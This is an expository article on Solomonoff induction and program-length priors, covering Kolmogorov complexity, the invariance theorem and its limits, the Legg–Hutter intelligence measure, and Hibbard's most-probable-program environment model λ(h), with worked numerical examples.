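# Choosing an environment model by program length: Solomonoff priors and the shortest explanation of an agent's history

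## The agent's history, programs as hypotheses, and Bayes' theorem

Solomonoff induction is a method of prediction that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of past data, with shorter programs starting out more probable than longer ones. It is named after the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff, whose *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964) assigned probabilities to sequences of symbols according to the lengths of the programs that output them. An agent, meaning anything that acts and receives observations in return, can use the method to learn about its surroundings by looking for programs that would have turned its past actions into its past observations and using those programs to predict what it will observe next.

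Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) describes an agent that averages over all the programs that fit its history. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes an agent that uses only the most probable program given everything observed so far, written λ(h). The two agents share most of their mathematics.

### Actions, observations and programs

At each discrete time step t, the agent sends an action a_t to the environment and receives an observation o_t, each from a finite set. The history h = (a_1, o_1, ..., a_t, o_t) records every action and observation so far, and it is the only data the agent can learn from. Hutter splits each observation into an ordinary part and a numerical reward. The agent tries to accumulate reward, but for the purpose of learning, it predicts the reward like any other part of the observation.

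An agent faces a lamp with a button. At each step it can press the button or wait, and it then sees light or dark. In its first three steps, it presses and sees light, waits and sees light, then presses and sees dark. At least three rules would have produced this history.

| Program | Rule | Next observation if the agent waits | Next observation if it presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toggle | Each press switches the lamp on or off | dark | light |
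| Clock | Light, light, dark, over and over, whatever the agent does | light | light |
| Recording | Light, light, dark, then no further output | none | none |

All three programs fit the history perfectly but predict different futures. The agent could distinguish the toggle from the clock by waiting, but not by pressing again. An environment program therefore has to take actions as input and give observations as output, rather than just list observations, so it also predicts what would follow actions the agent has not tried.

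Solomonoff and Hutter make "every rule" precise using Turing machines, the abstract model of computation that Alan Turing introduced in 1936. A Turing machine has a finite set of internal states, a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes them, and a finite table that determines the next move from the current state and the symbol under the head. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which computer scientists widely accept, Turing machines can carry out any possible computation. Turing also proved that some of them are universal. A universal machine reads a program, which describes another machine, from its tape and simulates that machine on whatever data follow. Infinitely many universal machines exist, so the theory requires choosing one as the reference machine U. Program lengths depend on this choice, but the length of the shortest program for a given output differs between any two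 universal machines by at most a constant number of bits.

With U fixed, a hypothesis is just a string of bits q. Write a(h) for the actions in the history and o(h) for the observations. Then

o(h) = U(q, a(h))

means that program q, running on U with the actions as input, outputs exactly the observations in h. Hutter adds a condition on timing. The program must write observation o_k after reading action a_k and before reading a_(k+1), and he uses the word "chronological" for machines that work this way. Without the condition, a hypothesis could account for today's observation by tomorrow's action.

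### Prefix-free programs and the length prior

The agent needs a probability for each program before any data arrive. The length prior gives program q the weight 2^-|q|, where |q| is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.

There are 2^n strings of n bits, each with weight 2^-n, so the weights of all strings of any one length add up to 1. Over all lengths, the total is infinite. To fix this, we allow only a prefix-free set of programs, in which no program is the beginning of another. The machine needs this restriction anyway, because the program and its input can sit on the same tape and something has to mark where the program stops.

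In a language with only four programs, 0, 10, 110 and 111, the programs have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. Adding 11 as a fifth program raises the total to 5/4, and a machine that has read 11 then has no way to determine whether to start running or keep reading.

Kraft's inequality is the general result that the weights 2^-|q| in any prefix-free set add up to at most 1. It can be proved by imagining a fair coin tossed forever, with 0 written down for heads and 1 for tails. The chance that the sequence begins with a given program q is 2^-|q|. Since no program is the beginning of another, the sequence can begin with at most one of them, so these chances add up to at most 1. The total can be less than 1. Without 111, for example, the four-program language has a total weight of 7/8, because one time in eight the sequence begins with none of the remaining programs. Dividing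 every weight by 7/8 would make the total 1 without changing comparisons between programs.

Hutter describes Solomonoff's prior for a string as the probability that a universal machine's output starts with that string when fair coin flips fill its input tape. Short programs get more weight because random coin flips are more likely to produce them.

Making programs prefix-free adds little to their length. In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Lang puts a header in front of each program. The header is a run of 1s, then a 0, then the program's length in binary. The number of 1s equals the number of digits in that length. With ordinary binary numerals, a 1,000-bit program has a ten-digit length, so the header takes 10 + 1 + 10 = 21 bits.

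A preference for simplicity does not by itself determine the formula 2^-|q|. Hutter notes that any decreasing function of complexity would favour simple strings, and that the axioms of probability impose a further condition. Weights of 3^-|q| would also favour short programs and add up to no more than 1. The reason to prefer 2^-|q| is that it is the probability of generating q by flipping a fair coin once for each bit.

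### Bayes' theorem for programs

Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the data:

P(q|h) = P(h|q) × 2^-|q| / P(h)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of program q once the agent has seen history h. The likelihood P(h|q) is the probability that q produces the observations in h, given the actions in h. The actions contribute no factor of their own because the agent chose them. P(h) is the sum of P(h|q) × 2^-|q| over all programs. It is the same for every q, so it does not affect comparisons between programs, and λ(h) is the program with the largest P(h|q) × 2^-|q|.

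A deterministic program has a likelihood of 1 if it reproduces every observation and 0 if it gets any wrong, which rules it out permanently. The relative weights of the remaining programs depend only on their lengths. Suppose, for illustration, that the clock takes 10 bits, the recording 11 and the toggle 12, and that no other program fits the history so far. Their weights are then in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. The agent waits and sees dark. For this step the clock outputs light and the recording outputs nothing, so the toggle now has a posterior of 1 despite being the longest. If the agent had instead pressed and seen light, the clock and the toggle would both have remained, still at 4 : 1.

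The recording competes with the toggle here only because the history is so short. A recording of t such observations needs about t bits, so after a thousand steps its weight is about 2^-1000, while the toggle stays the same length. Hibbard makes the more general point that a program gets shorter when it puts the logic common to many observations into one function, so he sees a search for short programs as the agent's way of learning scientific laws.

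Noise can eliminate a deterministic program even when its rule is correct. If the lamp's sensor errs at random one time in ten, the first error eliminates the deterministic toggle program. A stochastic program, which uses random numbers or computes probabilities directly, can contain the same rule together with the error rate. After three correct predictions, its likelihood is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. A fourth observation that contradicts the rule multiplies this by 0.1, which reduces the likelihood to 0.0729 but doesn't eliminate the program.

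A deterministic program can account for errors only by listing them. For 100 errors scattered over 1,000 observations, the list takes about 460 bits and does not help predict the next error. Hutter similarly expects noise in realistic environments to make the complexity of the observations grow in proportion to their number, even when simple rules govern the underlying world.

An agent that averages over programs can still manage with deterministic ones. There is one such program for each pattern of errors, and together they spread their probability much as a single stochastic program would. For sequence prediction, Lang proves that feeding random bits to a universal machine gives exactly the same probabilities as picking a stochastic law at random, with a bias towards laws that have short descriptions, and then sampling the data from it. An agent that keeps only one program has to put the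 noise inside that program, so Hibbard lets his programs be stochastic. He also does this because quantum mechanics makes the environment uncertain at the deepest level and the agent sees only part of it.

### Programs that fall silent

Just before the fourth observation, the weights of the clock, the recording and the toggle are 4 : 2 : 1, and the agent is about to wait. The clock predicts light, so light gets a probability of 4/7. The toggle predicts dark, which gets 1/7. The recording has the remaining 2/7 but outputs nothing, so that probability isn't assigned to any observation.

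A semimeasure is a probability-like function that allows for this leak, because the values it gives to a history's possible continuations may add up to less than the value it gives to the history itself. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) traces the gap to machines that stop producing output after some finite amount, whatever further input they receive, so the probability of going on "gets lost". Kraft's inequality also allows a shortfall, but it is fixed at the start, while the leak can recur at every step of the history.

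Hibbard fixes this by dividing the probability of each possible observation by the sum of those probabilities, which here turns 4/7 and 1/7 into 4/5 and 1/5. We can't simply exclude silent programs from the start, because no algorithm can identify them all. A program that has printed nothing for a million steps may still print something on the next. Hibbard avoids the problem by using a language of finite stochastic loop programs. These have fixed memory and bounded loops, so they always finish, and for any given sequence of actions the probabilities of the possible observation sequences add up to exactly 1.

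People disagree about what, if anything, the lost probability means. Lang likens it to the possibility that the universe ends at that moment. Sterkenburg doubts such readings because one could encode the end of the universe in the data like any other event. He regards semimeasures mainly as a formal necessity, because admitting them makes the class of hypotheses broad enough to contain a mixture of all its own members. His view seems safer, since the lost probability results from how Turing machines work and wasn't introduced to represent the end of the universe.

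### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

*The complexity of finite objects and the development of the concepts* (Zvonkin and Levin, 1970) describes an object's complexity as the smallest number of binary signs from which one can recover the object. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, because there are too few short programs to describe most long strings. There are fewer than 2^(n-10) bit strings shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in 1,024 n-bit strings can have a program that saves more than ten bits.

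Hibbard defines K(h), for a history h, as the length of the shortest program q for which o(h) = U(q, a(h)). The program receives the actions as input, so it has to account only for the observations. With the invented lengths above, K(h) for the first three steps at the lamp is 10 bits, the length of the clock program. No algorithm can compute K in general, but a search can approach it from above by finding shorter and shorter programs.

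Under deterministic programs, the shortest program that fits and the most probable one are the same thing. Stochastic programs break the tie between them, because a program can now gain by being short or by making the data likely. An inequality in Hutter's list of the properties of K connects the two. For any computable probability distribution P,

K(x) ≤ K(P) − log2 P(x) + a constant.

One way to describe x is to first describe a distribution P, which takes K(P) bits, and then specify x with a code suited to P, which takes about −log2 P(x) bits. The shortest description of x can't be much longer than the sum of these two lengths.

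### Occam, Epicurus and the origins of the method

Hutter bases the method on two old maxims. Occam's razor is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts, and Epicurus's principle is to keep every explanation that fits. Hutter's average follows both, because the length prior gives every program some weight and shorter programs more. Hibbard acknowledges that λ(h) follows Occam's razor but not Epicurus's principle, and he gives the sum over all programs as an alternative.

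In a 1964 paper, Solomonoff proposed several models of induction, one of them equivalent to Bayes' theorem with a prior based on program length. He warned in the abstract that the paper contained few rigorous results. Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the same notion of complexity in the 1960s, so Sterkenburg counts three founders of the field. Leonid Levin, Kolmogorov's student, made the prediction theory precise in 1970 and 1971, using semimeasures as the hypotheses.

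In 1978 Jorma Rissanen introduced a related idea to statistics, called minimum description length. He used statistical codes instead of a universal machine, and chose the hypothesis that minimizes the length of its own description plus the length of the data's description given that hypothesis. This is the calculation behind Hutter's inequality, applied to a class of models small enough for statisticians to work with.

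None of this work included an agent, so the data did not depend on what the predictor did. Around 2000, Hutter made actions an input to the environment program and combined the mixture with sequential decision theory. The result was AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses actions to maximise expected reward. In two 2012 papers, Hibbard replaced the Turing machines with finite stochastic loop programs and the mixture with the single program λ(h), because he wanted an environment model that an agent could, at least in principle, compute in finite time.

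## Choosing the language in which program length is measured

The example stipulated lengths of 10, 11 and 12 bits for the clock, the recording and the toggle, but real lengths depend on the reference machine. In a language with a one-symbol command for flipping a switch, the toggle could be shorter than the clock. An agent that keeps only λ(h) would then expect dark instead of light after waiting.

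The shortest rule for a number sequence also depends on the language in which the rule is written. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter ask how to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule 2k gives 10 as the next term, while 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The second rule fits because it equals 2k plus 2(k−1)(k−2)(k−3)(k−4), and this added term is zero for the first four values of k. The first rule is much shorter in ordinary notation, but a language with a single symbol for the whole polynomial could make the second one shorter.

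### The invariance theorem

The invariance theorem limits how far two languages can disagree. Let U and V be universal machines, and let K_U(x) and K_V(x) be the Kolmogorov complexities of x on each. Because U is universal, it has an interpreter for V, meaning a program that reads any V program and carries it out. If the interpreter is c bits long, then for every x

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

To prove this, put the interpreter in front of the shortest program for x on V. The combined program outputs x on U and has length K_V(x) + c, so K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c. Swapping the machines gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c′, where c′ is the length of an interpreter for U that runs on V. The two complexities therefore differ by at most the length of the longer interpreter.

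U must be able to separate the interpreter from the V program that follows it. The definition of a universal machine in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) ensures this by requiring every program that produces output to have the form I(i)p, where I(i) is a prefix-free code for machine number i and p is a program for that machine. The proof also works for environment programs, since the interpreter can pass on the agent's actions as they arrive.

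The constant c is the same for every x, so it matters less as the history grows. Sterkenburg bounds its effect on prediction, counting a loss of −log2 p bits whenever a predictor gave probability p to what happened. On any sequence, a mixture's total loss exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most −log2 of that predictor's prior weight. Changing to a machine with a 100-bit interpreter therefore adds at most 100 bits to the bound, however long the agent predicts. Leike and Hutter (2015) similarly note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of machine changes the number of wrong predictions on a computable sequence by only a constant.

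### What the constant hides

An interpreter of 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, would be very short, but it can still change a program's prior weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. To make up for that, the agent would need 100 observations that are each twice as probable under the program as under its rival.

The constant can also be far larger. Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tosses a coin a million times to get a string s. On an ordinary universal machine, which he calls U_nice, s almost certainly has no short program, and its probability is about 2^-1,000,000. He then defines a machine U_bad as follows:

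- Given the program 0, it outputs s.
- Given a 1 followed by y, it runs y on U_nice.

U_bad is universal, because it can run any U_nice program with one extra bit. But on U_bad the probability of s is more than 1/2. The invariance theorem still holds, though the interpreter U_nice needs to run U_bad's programs is about a million bits long.

Anyone who has already seen the history can use this trick to get any explanation they like. For the lamp, they could build a machine on which the program 0 outputs light, light, dark and then light forever. That program has weight 1/2, and all the others together have at most 1/2, so it is λ(h) until an observation contradicts it. After that, the remaining programs have the same relative weights as on the original machine, because each is one bit longer.

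Choosing the machine before seeing the history prevents this, since nobody could build in a million coin tosses they hadn't seen, but it doesn't make the constant small. Leike and Hutter point out that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, the theory doesn't guarantee fewer than m errors in the first m predictions. A poor choice of language could therefore lead a short-lived agent to make errors throughout its life.

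Wood and colleagues show that there is very little in the theory to rule out a poor choice. If we group the programs of a universal machine by their prefixes I(i), the probability it gives to a string x becomes

M(x) = Σ_i 2^-|I(i)| ν_i(x),

where ν_i(x) is the probability that machine i outputs a string starting with x when its input is random bits. This is a mixture in which the length of each prefix sets the weight of one hypothesis. They also prove the converse. Take any positive weights that add up to at most 1 and that a program can approximate from below. Some universal machine then has the resulting mixture as its Solomonoff prior. So choosing a machine amounts to choosing weights, and someone who wants a favourite theory to start with a probability of 0.4 can find a machine that does it.

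An agent that keeps only one program doesn't count the theory's full weight of 0.4. A single program's weight is a power of 1/2, so the machine can give the theory 0.4 only through several programs whose weights add up to it, for example 1/4, 1/8, 1/64 and so on. The mixture counts all of them, but λ(h) compares programs one at a time and counts only the 1/4.

Wood and colleagues find priors that dominate every hypothesis in the class but don't come from any universal machine. Every Solomonoff prior loses some probability at each step to programs that stop producing output, whereas their counterexample loses none at the first step. This difference has nothing to do with simplicity. The usual convergence proofs need only dominance, so they leave open whether Solomonoff priors have any advantage for induction over other dominant priors.

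### The Legg–Hutter measure and Hibbard's result

The choice of machine has even more influence when the length prior weights test questions. Legg and Hutter define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. One environment might be a game in which the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and earns a reward for each correct guess. Rewards are never negative, and no environment can pay out more than 1 in total. For an agent π and an environment μ, let V(π, μ) be the expected total reward. The agent's score is

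Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^-K(μ) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments that respect the limit on reward, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ. Simple environments count for more because Legg and Hutter want to reward agents for using Occam's razor.

In 2009 Hibbard, in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that a suitable machine can make this score depend almost entirely on one environment. For any environment μ and any ε > 0, there is a universal machine on which every agent π has

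V(π, μ)/2 ≤ Υ(π) < V(π, μ)/2 + ε.

His construction resembles Müller's U_bad. The program 1 computes the chosen environment, which therefore has weight 1/2. Programs that start with between one and n zeros followed by a 1 never halt. Programs that start with n + 1 zeros run the rest of their code on an ordinary universal machine. All other environments together have weight at most 2^-n, and n can be as large as we like.

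With n = 10, an agent that earns 0.9 in the chosen environment scores between 0.45 and 0.451, while an agent that earns nothing there and does perfectly everywhere else scores less than 0.001. Legg and Hutter wanted to measure how well an agent does across a wide range of environments, and they mention that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless if someone changed the rules of chess. On a machine whose one-bit program encodes chess, Deep Blue would outscore a general learner that plays chess badly.

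AIXI has the highest possible score if the measure uses the same machine as AIXI's own prior. Hibbard's extended version (2008) describes an environment that contains a table of AIXI's first n actions, gives AIXI no reward for them and gives some other agent full reward. If this environment is assigned the one-bit program and the first n steps carry most of the weight given to reward, the other agent can outscore AIXI. Leike and Hutter later proved that changing the prior can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and the score of any computable rule for choosing actions arbitrarily close to the maximum. They call the measure "entirely subjective". They also show that no invariance theorem is possible for AIXI, partly because a bad prior can stop it from exploring.

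These results are worse for the Legg–Hutter measure than Müller's example is for prediction. Observations can correct a predictor that starts with a bad prior, but the Legg–Hutter score uses the prior weights directly, so a distortion in them remains.

Giving all environments equal weight doesn't help. Hibbard considers environments with a finite number of states that never return to an earlier state. If all such environments with the same number of states count equally, every agent gets the same score, the average reward, because the past of such an environment provides no information about its future. Some unequal weighting is therefore necessary, and the remaining hope is that there is a good reason to prefer the weighting from one machine over the others.

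### The search for a natural machine

Legg and Hutter suggested choosing the universal machine with the fewest states, as Hibbard recalls in his book. This would rule out U_bad, since a machine needs a very large table of rules to store a million random bits. But the count is only meaningful for a fixed tape alphabet, because a designer can save states by adding symbols. Several machines might also tie for the fewest states. A tiny machine can still need long programs for ordinary arithmetic, so it isn't clear that this choice would give sensible program lengths.

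Müller noticed that unnatural machines are hard to imitate, and he tried to use this to choose among machines. For example, U_bad needs one bit to imitate U_nice, whereas U_nice needs all of s to imitate U_bad. He proposed letting universal machines imitate each other at random and finding how much time the process spends on each one.

The process starts with a universal machine and feeds it a random bit. After reading the bit, the machine treats the rest of its input as some machine, possibly a different one, would treat its whole input. The process moves to that machine and repeats. If only one of the two possible bits leads to a universal machine, the process uses that bit. If the share of time spent at each machine settles to a fixed distribution, these shares can serve as the machines' probabilities. Averaging over all machines with these weights then gives each string a probability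 that doesn't depend on any one machine.

Unfortunately, the process doesn't settle down. Müller constructs an endless chain of universal machines M1, M2, M3, .... Machine M_i reads i bits. If they are all zeros, it switches to an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it becomes M_(i+1). The chance of moving to the next machine is 1/2 at M1, 3/4 at M2, 7/8 at M3 and so on, and the product of these chances is about 0.29. A process that starts at M1 therefore has at least about a 29% chance of never returning, so no stationary distribution exists.

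Müller then restricts the process to smaller sets of machines, and it works for some of them. But if we relabel the outputs of every machine in such a set with a computable permutation of strings, the new set works just as well and gives each relabelled string the probability of the original. Nothing in the mathematics favours one set over the other. He compares this to describing the state of a gas, where one person lists the particles' positions first and another lists their velocities first. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, because the same kind of relabelling will always be possible.

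His result about his own process is a theorem, but he argues for the general conclusion by analogy. I think the argument shows that there is no unique answer, but not that all machines are equally good choices. Swapping every 0 for a 1 takes only a short interpreter, so two machines related in that way are nearly equivalent, whereas turning U_nice into U_bad takes a million bits. But judging which renamings are short also requires a language. In 2015 Leike and Hutter wrote that "no answer is in sight".

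### Practical options

No machine is the natural choice for measuring program length, so a designer who chooses a language is making assumptions about the environment. Sterkenburg describes this as the standard Bayesian position, on which every prior expresses assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely. Designers can choose from roughly three kinds of language.

A minimal universal machine leaves little room to bias the result towards a preferred answer, and anyone can check its definition. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) chose BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, for a practical version of the Legg–Hutter test, and added an instruction for random numbers. They generated random programs, discarded those that ran too long, and used the rest as environments for six agents, from one that acted at random to an approximation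 of AIXI. In runs of 100,000 steps, the agents' scores ranked them in the order Legg and Veness expected. Changing the number of tape symbols or swapping the positions of reward and observation made little difference to the results.

That is mildly encouraging, but Legg and Veness tried only BF, and a short program in one BF variant can interpret another. A comparison with a very different language would have been a harder test. They expect a language like Lisp to favour environments built from lists, and one like Prolog to favour environments with logical rules. Among the BF environments they looked at, programs of fewer than five symbols did little of interest, and many of those with about thirty seemed incomprehensible.

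In an ordinary programming language, short programs can express arithmetic, loops and shared functions. Hibbard recommends a language with numerical actions and observations, because people describe the physical world mostly in numbers and numbers let an agent recognise that 20.1 is close to 20.2. He accepts that this skews the prior towards environments like ours, and intends it to. The encoding of observations also affects program length. If a camera reports 256 levels of brightness under scrambled code numbers, a program needs about 1,684 bits to unscramble them before it can use the fact that brightness usually changes gradually.

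Besides a programming language, the designer needs a compact code for its syntax, because counting characters would penalise long variable names. The invariance theorem doesn't apply under Hibbard's restriction to finite stochastic loop programs, because an interpreter written in that language has a fixed memory and can't run programs that need more. Two such languages may give similar lengths in practice, but no single constant bounds the difference for every program.

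A domain language has objects built in, such as switches and timers for the lamp. Legg and Veness mention a machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics, which could match the real world better but would be much harder to develop. The agent learns quickly if the built-in objects are the right ones, but if they are wrong, it can favor short programs built from them over a longer, correct program until enough data arrive. A designer can limit this problem with Müller's construction, in which programs that start with 0 use the domain language and programs that start with 1 run on a general machine. Every general program is then only one bit longer.

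One sign of a bad language is that simple regularities take many bits. Suppose the lamp lights on every thousandth press. A short program can describe this by counting the presses. Hibbard's example of an inefficient representation is a table that lists what happens in every state, because n bits of memory require 2^n states. For this lamp, the table needs 2,000 rows, one for each combination of 1,000 states and two actions. Each row takes about 11 bits to give the next state and the observation, so the whole table takes about 22,000 bits.

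The other sign is that the selected model changes when the language does. The invariance theorem gives a way to check for this. If hypothesis A's program is more than c + c′ bits shorter than hypothesis B's on machine V, A's program is also shorter on U, because moving to U can lengthen A's program by at most c bits and shorten B's by at most c′. Evidence also counts towards this margin, since a hypothesis gives the history the same likelihood in either language. Each observation that A makes twice as probable as B does adds one bit.

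With two 100-bit interpreters, a hypothesis that leads by more than 200 bits therefore stays ahead in the second language. The shortest interpreters may be unknown, but any working pair gives a valid threshold, though it may be higher than necessary. A smaller lead might not survive the change of language, which the designer can check by writing both hypotheses in the second language. The clock's lead over the toggle was two bits, so adding one command to the language could reverse it.

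## Scoring programs against a history and finding the most probable one

Once a designer has fixed the language, every program has a definite length, and the agent can start comparing programs against its history. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, drops P(h) from Bayes' theorem, since it is the same for every program, and defines

λ(h) = argmax_q P(h|q) × 2^-|q|,

which means the program q that makes the product on the right as large as possible.

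Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, point out that the maximum defining λ(h) always exists, even though an infinite set of numbers need not have a largest member. The weights 2^-|q| add up to at most 1, so no more than 1,000 programs can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more, and multiplying a weight by the likelihood can't increase it. Similarly, only finitely many programs have a product above any given positive threshold, and if any do, one of them has the largest product.

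### The two-part code length

The products get tiny as the history grows, so it is easier to work with their logarithms. Taking logarithms to base 2 and changing the sign gives

−log2 (P(h|q) × 2^-|q|) = |q| − log2 P(h|q).

The program with the largest product has the smallest total on the right, which is its two-part code length. The first part is the length of the program, and the second is the number of bits needed to encode the observations given the program and the agent's actions. Each extra bit in either part halves the program's posterior probability.

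Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, derive the same sum from Bayes' theorem and describe it as a balance. A complicated hypothesis can account for every observation, including measurement errors, but takes many bits to state, while a trivial hypothesis takes almost none but requires writing out the data in full.

The second part is measured in bits because probabilities correspond to code lengths. By Kraft's inequality, some prefix-free code gives an outcome of probability p a codeword of about −log2 p bits. An outcome with probability 1/8, for example, gets three bits. An outcome with probability 0.9 should get about 0.15 bits, but no codeword is that short. An encoder can instead treat a whole sequence of observations as one outcome, and rounding up then adds less than one bit in total.

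Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the example of a 10,000-bit sequence with about four times as many 0s as 1s and no other pattern. Suppose exactly 8,000 of the bits are 0s. A program that gives 0 a probability of 0.8 at every step needs 0.32 bits for each 0 and 2.32 bits for each 1, or about 7,219 bits for the data. A program that treats every bit as a fair coin toss needs 10,000. The biased program therefore has the higher posterior if it is less than 2,781 bits longer than the fair one.

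Grünwald argues that −log2 P is the only reasonable length for the second part. If the data come from a program's distribution, this code has the shortest expected length. Any other code would suit a different distribution, so the program would score well on data that came from somewhere else.

Vitányi and Li also study a version that uses Kolmogorov complexity for both parts, and it can give a different answer. Under a fair-coin program, twenty 1s in a row have a probability of 2^-20, so they take 20 bits to encode, the same as any other sequence of that length. Encoding them by Kolmogorov complexity needs far fewer bits because a short program prints them, even though the coin program didn't predict that regularity. The two versions agree when the data look like a typical random output of each hypothesis under consideration and the hypotheses are typical of the prior. Hibbard's λ(h) uses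 the probabilities, so patterns that a program didn't predict don't raise its score.

### Hibbard's three-step history

Deterministic programs that fit the history need no bits for the data, so only their length affects their score. A longer stochastic program can rank above a shorter one if it gives the observations a high enough probability.

Hibbard works through a small case. The agent can take action a or b and observes 0 or 1, and its history is

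h = (a, 1, a, 0, b, 1).

A memoryless program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. Its likelihood is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128.

He compares this with a program that has two internal states, s0 and s1, and starts in s0. Each row of the table gives the probabilities of the next state and observation.

| State and action | s0, observe 0 | s0, observe 1 | s1, observe 0 | s1, observe 1 |
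|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0, a | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| s0, b | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| s1, a | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s1, b | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The agent can't see the state, so the likelihood is a sum over every path of states that could have produced the observations. There are two such paths here:

- The program stays in s0 for the first two steps and then moves to s1. This has probability 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.024.
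- The program moves to s1, back to s0 and then to s1 again. This has probability 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.2.

The likelihood is therefore 0.024 + 0.2 = 0.224.

The agent can keep one running total for each state instead of listing every path, since the number of paths can double with every step. After the first observation, the totals are 0.3 for s0 and 0.5 for s1. After the second, they are 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.56 for s0 and 0 for s1. After the third, the total for s1 is 0.56 × 0.4 = 0.224.

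The observations take 2.97 bits to encode under the memoryless program and 2.16 bits under the two-state program, so the two-state program is more probable only if it is less than 0.81 bits longer. Since lengths are whole numbers, it would have to be no longer than the memoryless program. That is hard to imagine, because the memoryless program contains one probability and the two-state program contains twelve. Each row needs three, and the fourth entry is 1 minus their sum.

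With only three observations, better predictions can offset only a little extra program length. Even a program that prints 1, 0, 1 with certainty would gain less than three bits over the memoryless one. If the two-state program were 50 bits longer and kept gaining 0.27 bits per observation, its average here, it would become more probable than the memoryless one after about 186 observations.

### Three programs on a longer history

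A longer illustration, with the same actions and observations but invented lengths, shows the lead changing hands. Let t be the number of observations, and suppose that these are the only programs:

- The coin gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each, at every step. It is 10 bits long.
- The rule predicts 1 after action a and 0 after action b, each with probability 0.9. It is 25 bits long.
- The lookup table prints the recorded observations in order. It is 12 + t bits long.

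The coin uses one bit to encode each observation. The rule uses 0.152 bits for an observation it predicted correctly and 3.32 bits for an error. The table already contains every observation, so encoding the data takes no additional bits.

| History | Program | Program bits | Data bits | Total | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 observations, 2 errors | Coin | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0.77 |
| | Rule | 25 | 9.4 | 34.4 | 0.04 |
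| | Table | 32 | 0 | 32 | 0.19 |
| 40 observations, 4 errors | Coin | 10 | 40 | 50 | 0.01 |
| | Rule | 25 | 18.8 | 43.8 | 0.98 |
| | Table | 52 | 0 | 52 | 0.003 |

A difference of d bits between two totals corresponds to a posterior ratio of 2^d. At t = 20 the coin is two bits ahead of the table, so it is four times as probable, and 4.4 bits ahead of the rule, so it is about 21 times as probable.

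The rule was right 90% of the time in both histories, but it lost at t = 20 because there were too few observations to offset its length, which is 15 bits more than the coin's. With one error in ten, the rule needs an average of 0.47 bits per observation, 0.53 fewer than the coin, so it becomes more probable than the coin after about 29 observations.

At t = 40, λ(h) is neither the shortest program that could have produced the history, which is the coin, nor the shortest that was certain to produce it, which is the table. Each new observation adds one bit to the coin's data or one bit to the table's program, so the table's total stays two bits longer than the coin's.

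### A search that always ends

So far the candidates were given. To find λ(h) among all programs, the agent needs a language in which it can score every candidate, and Hibbard uses finite stochastic loop programs for this. They are programs in an ordinary procedural language with four conditions:

- Every array has a fixed size, declared in advance.
- No function calls itself, directly or through other functions.
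- The number of times a loop will run is set before the loop starts, which rules out "while" loops.
- The language includes a generator of truly random numbers.

The first two conditions mean that a compiler can work out the program's total memory before it runs. The third means that the program always finishes. The program keeps the contents of its memory from one action to the next, so it can count button presses or remember that a lamp is on. Such a program, written out as a table of states, is a Markov decision process, and the two-state table above is a small example.

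Hibbard defends the memory limit on physical grounds. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that the observable universe can hold no more than 10^120 bits of information. That number grows with the square of the universe's age, so Hibbard estimates a limit of 10^124 bits would be safe for a trillion years.

If each random draw has finitely many outcomes, the agent can also compute the likelihood of any loop program exactly. It follows the program through every outcome of every draw and adds up the probabilities of the runs that produce the observations in h.

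What remains is that there are infinitely many programs to score. Hibbard's Proposition 4.1 states that the agent can nevertheless find λ(h) in a finite amount of computation, and the proof uses the lookup table:

1. For any history h, let q0 be the program that prints the recorded observations o_1, ..., o_t in order, whatever the agent does. Let n be its length.
2. The table is deterministic and fits the history, so P(h|q0) = 1 and its product is 2^-n. The product for λ(h) must be at least that large.
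3. Let q be any program longer than n bits. Its likelihood is at most 1, so its product is at most 2^-|q|, which is less than 2^-n.
4. So no program longer than n bits can be λ(h). There are finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and the agent can score them all and keep the best.

In the illustration, the table for 40 observations is 52 bits long. There are almost 2^53, or about nine million billion, bit strings of up to that length. Because the language is prefix-free, at most half of them can be valid programs, but the agent still has to handle the rest. At a million strings a second, the search would take about 285 years, and each further observation doubles that time. Hibbard accepts that an exhaustive search is useless in practice, since the computation it needs grows exponentially with the length of the history.

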